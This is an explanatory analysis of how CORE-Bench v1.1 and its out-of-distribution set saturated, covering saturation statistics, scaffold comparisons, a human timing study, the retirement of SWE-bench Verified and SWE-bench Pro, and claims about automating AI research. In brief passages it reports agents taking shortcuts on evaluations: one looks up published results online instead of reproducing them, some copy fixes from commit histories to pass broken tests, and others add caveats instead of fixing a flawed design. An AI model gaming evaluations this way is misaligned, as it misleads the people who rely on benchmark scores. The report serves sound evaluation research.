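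### The corrected scores are still close to 100%

Removing the shortcuts did not lower the top scores. Nadgir and colleagues ran 20 agents on v1.1, and the best one, CORE-Agent with Opus 4.6, solved all 39 tasks. Five more solved 38 tasks, or 97.4% (four according to the paper's text, but five in its results table). All five used Codex CLI, OpenAI's coding agent, and four of them ran the same model, GPT-5.4, with different settings for reasoning effort or parallel subagents, so their tie partly reflects how similar they are. Scores still differ further down, where five agents got between 82% and 85% and one got 51%.

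The team also built CORE-Bench OOD (for "out of distribution"), which has ten tasks from engineering, five from physics, two from economics and two from computer science. The 12 agents they tested on it, all using Codex CLI, scored between 84% and 100%. The top five scored at least 89.5%, and two of them solved all 19 tasks. This is decent evidence that the agents' skill isn't limited to the original three fields, although 19 tasks are few and the two from computer science are in one of those fields.

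The team started with 30 tasks, removed 12 and added 6. They then examined the tasks that 12 Codex CLI runs had got wrong, removed five more and regraded one, which left 19 tasks. The published scores appear to come from the same 12 runs. The five tasks may well have been broken, but removing tasks that agents failed tends to raise the scores, and this second round would not have caught tasks that agents passed through a shortcut.

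The original 30 tasks are probably the private test set that Kapoor, in *CORE-Bench is solved (using Opus 4.5 with Claude Code)*, promised to open. Nadgir and colleagues say they wrote them at the same time as CORE-Bench Hard, which fits, but neither text identifies them as that test set.

### How close is too close to tell apart?

Nadgir and colleagues took their test for saturation from Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, who studied 60 benchmarks for language models. The test compares the best score, s₁, with the fifth best, s₅. It treats the top five as indistinguishable if

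s₁ − s₅ ≤ 1.96 × √(s₁(1 − s₁)/m + s₅(1 − s₅)/m)

In this formula, m is usually n, the number of tasks, but Akhtar and colleagues use √n. Their benchmarks range from a few dozen to several hundred thousand questions. With m = n, the largest ones would have such small margins of error that they would hardly ever count as saturated.

The √n makes the test very lax for a single small benchmark. The 39 tasks of v1.1 count as about 6.2, so a perfect agent would be "indistinguishable" from any agent that scored above 62%, which means solving at least 25 of the 39 tasks. By Fisher's exact test, two equally good agents would differ by 14 tasks in this way about 3 times in 100,000.

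Still, the finding survives with the ordinary n:

| Benchmark | Gap between first and fifth | Margin with √n | Margin with n |
|---|---|---|---|
| CORE-Bench v1.1 | 2.6 points | 12.4 points | 5.0 points |
| CORE-Bench OOD | 10.5 points | 28.8 points | 13.8 points |

The formula also gives a perfect score zero uncertainty, so the margins in the last column are, if anything, too narrow.

A test like this shows only that 39 tasks are too few to rank the agents, not that the agents are equally good. By the usual formula, a benchmark would need about 140 tasks for a gap between 95% and 99% to be statistically significant. One remedy is a larger benchmark of similar difficulty, which Akhtar and colleagues recommend alongside harder tasks. They found that benchmarks with more questions tend to be less saturated. Enlarging CORE-Bench would take a lot of work, because people have to reproduce each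 paper by hand before adding it.

Akhtar and colleagues also define a saturation index, which is stricter than the yes-or-no test. The index is exp(−R²), where R is the gap divided by its standard error, and they call saturation high from 0.7 upwards. The yes-or-no test counts a benchmark as saturated if its index is above about 0.02. With √n, v1.1 scores 0.85 and CORE-Bench OOD scores 0.60, which is only "moderate". With plain n, the two values drop to 0.36 and 0.11. Across their 60 benchmarks, Akhtar and colleagues found that switching from √n to n hardly changed the ranking, but only 18% of the benchmarks stayed in the same band. So it is safe to say that v1.1 can't rank its top agents, but whether CORE-Bench OOD is saturated depends on the definition.

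By Akhtar and colleagues' index, 29 of the 60 benchmarks were saturated. Private test sets did not seem to reduce saturation, although only four of the 60 had one. Akhtar and colleagues don't regard saturation as bad in itself, because on a valid benchmark it can mean models have mastered the task. They advise creators to decide in advance when to revise or retire a benchmark, as the CORE-Bench team had partly done with its 80% trigger for the private set.

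### Cost, consistency and confidence

GPT-5.3-Codex and GPT-5.4 at its high reasoning setting both solved 38 of the 39 tasks in Codex CLI, but GPT-5.3-Codex cost about 60% less. Saturation makes this kind of comparison easier because when agents are equally accurate, a buyer doesn't have to decide how much an extra percentage point is worth. But dollar costs depend on prices at the time and on caching (reusing already processed text at a discount), which CORE-Agent does not do.

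To measure consistency, Nadgir and colleagues ran five Codex CLI agents five more times each. The more accurate agents were also more consistent, partly because an agent that passes nearly everything can't vary much.

After each of these runs, the team asked the agent how confident it was in its answers. The agents' average confidence was 32%, but they passed 93% of the time. Their confidence fell as more of their commands failed, but failed commands did not predict a wrong answer. No agent's confidence seemed to separate its right answers from its wrong ones better than random guessing would. Because scores were near 100%, the 975 runs contain only about 70 failures, spread over five agents, so a weak link between confidence and success would be easy to miss. A harder benchmark would produce more failures and so provide a better test of that link.

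A software update unexpectedly lowered GPT-5.1's score on v1.1. The model scored 87% in version 0.122 of Codex CLI, about 40% higher than in version 0.130.0. (The newer score was about 47% if the difference is in percentage points, or 62% if it is relative.) In the newer version, the agent produced a quarter as much output and ran two thirds as many commands. Nadgir and colleagues don't explain the drop. Catching such drops is one of the better reasons to keep running a saturated benchmark, because a sudden fall is easy to notice when an agent normally passes nearly everything.

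### The scaffold gap depends on the model

In December, CORE-Agent trailed Claude Code by 36 points with Opus 4.5. The v1.1 results include two more models and a third scaffold, the open-source OpenCode.

| Model | CORE-Agent | The model company's scaffold | OpenCode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5 | 82.1% | 89.7% (Claude Code) | 82.1% |
| Opus 4.6 | 100% | 92.3% (Claude Code) | 82.1% |
| GPT-5.4 | 51.3% | 94.9% (Codex CLI) | 84.6% |

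CORE-Agent had five hours per task, while the other scaffolds had 45 minutes. The reasoning settings also differ within the first two rows and for OpenCode in the third, and the tasks differ from December's. CORE-Agent's three-task lead over Claude Code with Opus 4.6 could easily be luck or a result of the longer time limit.

Even so, the perfect score makes it unlikely that CORE-Agent's detailed instructions hold back stronger models in general. The 44-point gap with GPT-5.4 is far too large to be due to chance, and CORE-Agent had the longer time limit in that comparison.

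In the logs, GPT-5.4 took 56% of its answers from images of figures when run with CORE-Agent, against 1% with Codex CLI, where it mostly used the code's output. Answers read from a figure were correct 93% of the time after a clean run, but only about half the time when the agent had abandoned the paper's code or given up. Agents that repaired the original code passed 95% of the time, and those that rewrote it from scratch passed 68%. Agents probably rewrite code mostly when they are already struggling, so the rewriting may not cause the failures.

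Opus 4.6 solved capsule-0851068 with the CORE-Agent scaffold, but GPT-5.4 failed it with the same scaffold. The links to the paper's data pointed to the wrong folder. GPT-5.4 did not repair them. It searched the web for the published results instead and submitted a number from the wrong experiment. Opus 4.6 found the same kind of broken link and fixed it. In Claude Code, Opus 4.6 also computed the right value, but it reached the 45-minute limit before submitting the answer. All agents in v1.1 have full web access, so GPT-5.4 might have passed without reproducing the result if it had submitted the right published number.

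Nadgir and colleagues also stress that scaffolds with equal scores fail on different tasks. Opus 4.5 failed seven tasks with CORE-Agent and seven with OpenCode, with only one in common. But if each set of seven failures were randomly distributed among the 39 tasks, the expected overlap would also be about one, so single runs can't separate the effect of the scaffold from luck. This problem also affects their finding that picking the best scaffold for each task would bring Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.4 to 100%, since taking the best of several attempts raises a score even if the scaffolds are identical.

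### Timing people with and without an agent

To find out whether agents save people time, Nadgir and colleagues ran a small randomized study on 20 papers outside the benchmark. Ten were award-winning machine learning papers and ten were social science papers from a collection by the Institute for Replication. Five evaluators each tried to reproduce one result from each of ten papers, using an agent for five papers and working manually on the other five, for a total of 50 sessions. The agent was Codex CLI with GPT-5.4 at its highest reasoning setting. In the manual sessions, evaluators could search the web but not use generative AI.

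Manual sessions lasted 2.11 times as long as sessions with an agent (p = 0.002). The true ratio is probably higher, because five of the 25 manual sessions hit the three-hour limit and none of the agent sessions did. In 19 of the 25 agent sessions (76%), the agent did everything itself apart from the initial setup. The same model and setting solved 97% of v1.1, but the two percentages aren't directly comparable, partly because the study's prompt told the agent to stop and ask for help after two or three failed attempts at the same error.

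The five evaluators also co-wrote the paper, and they knew in every session whether they had an agent. Someone who expects agents to help may work a little less hard without one. The team published the session logs so that others can check for this, but the logs can't remove the problem. The study measured time, not correctness, because the team had no verified answers beyond the numbers in the papers. It also didn't measure what people learn about the code and data when they reproduce a paper by hand.

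The study is better evidence that agents are useful than another point of accuracy on v1.1 would be. It gives less support for keeping the benchmark, since it didn't use any of the benchmark's tasks.

### What happened when SWE-bench was replaced

SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 bug-fixing tasks, was a repaired version of the original SWE-bench. By early 2026 progress had slowed, with the top score rising only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 tasks that the company's o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and they found serious faults in about 82 of the 138 (59.4%). Some tests, for example, required a function name that the task never mentioned. If nobody could fairly solve those 82, the highest legitimate score would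 be about 84%, not far above the 80.9% already reached.

OpenAI also found that GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash could each reproduce the original fix or details of the task text for some SWE-bench Verified tasks, so those tasks had been in their training data. Correcting the grader doesn't remove this contamination, so it is a better reason to retire a benchmark than a high score. OpenAI stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified scores in February 2026 and recommended SWE-bench Pro.

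The replacement, SWE-bench Pro, did not last long either. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that scores on its 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the tasks are broken, and it withdrew its recommendation of the benchmark. Agents must be passing some of the broken tasks, because otherwise no agent could score above roughly 70%. One reason is that some tests accept incomplete fixes. Another may be copying. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that the evaluation firm Artificial Analysis had already dropped SWE-bench Pro because some models took solutions from the projects' commit histories.

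Other organisations have not all done the same. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, published in September, has a section on SWE-bench Pro but none on SWE-bench Verified. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* page labels the benchmark "Flawed" but still lists it.

This history supports one of the points Nadgir and colleagues make, that a harder benchmark starts with its own undiscovered faults and researchers may switch to it before anyone has looked for them. But it doesn't show that researchers should have stayed with SWE-bench Verified, whose contamination nobody could undo.

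### CORE-Bench as evidence about automating research

In May 2026 Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, estimated at least a 60% chance that AI systems will be able to build their own successors without human involvement by the end of 2028. His evidence in *Automating AI Research* (Clark, 2026) includes CORE-Bench's rise from 21.5% to 95.5% and results from several other benchmarks. He warns that all benchmarks have flaws and says the overall trend is what matters.

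Part of that rise comes from the change of scaffold and the manual corrections, but the rise is still very large with the original grader's score of 77.8%. The bigger problem is that Clark puts it under the heading "Implementing entire scientific papers and doing the experiments", when CORE-Bench agents only rerun experiments that the papers' authors have already designed and coded.

Clark separates engineering from research, and concludes that AI can already automate much or perhaps all of AI engineering, but that it is unclear how much of the research it can do. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested the research part directly in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* The team, which includes several of the people behind CORE-Bench, gave agents the central questions of two unpublished machine learning papers, six days, $3,000 in model credits and computing power for experiments.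 The two papers' authors then graded the results as they would a conference submission.

The agents, running Opus 4.8, did all the engineering without human help, but both papers were clear rejections, with overall scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents tested their ideas on small or artificial datasets, gave up their most ambitious aims within ten hours and left more than half of the credits unspent. When AI reviewers criticised the research design, the agents added caveats instead of changing the design. A repeat of one project with GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex had nearly all the same problems.

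Kirgis and colleagues studied only two papers, and their graders knew that an AI had written the submissions and came with their own preferred answers to the questions. The team planned to repeat the test with more papers and newer models. Their results fit Clark's distinction for the models of mid-2026, in that the engineering CORE-Bench samples was no longer the main obstacle, and a high CORE-Bench score was little evidence of whether an agent could choose a good experiment or recognise a failed one.
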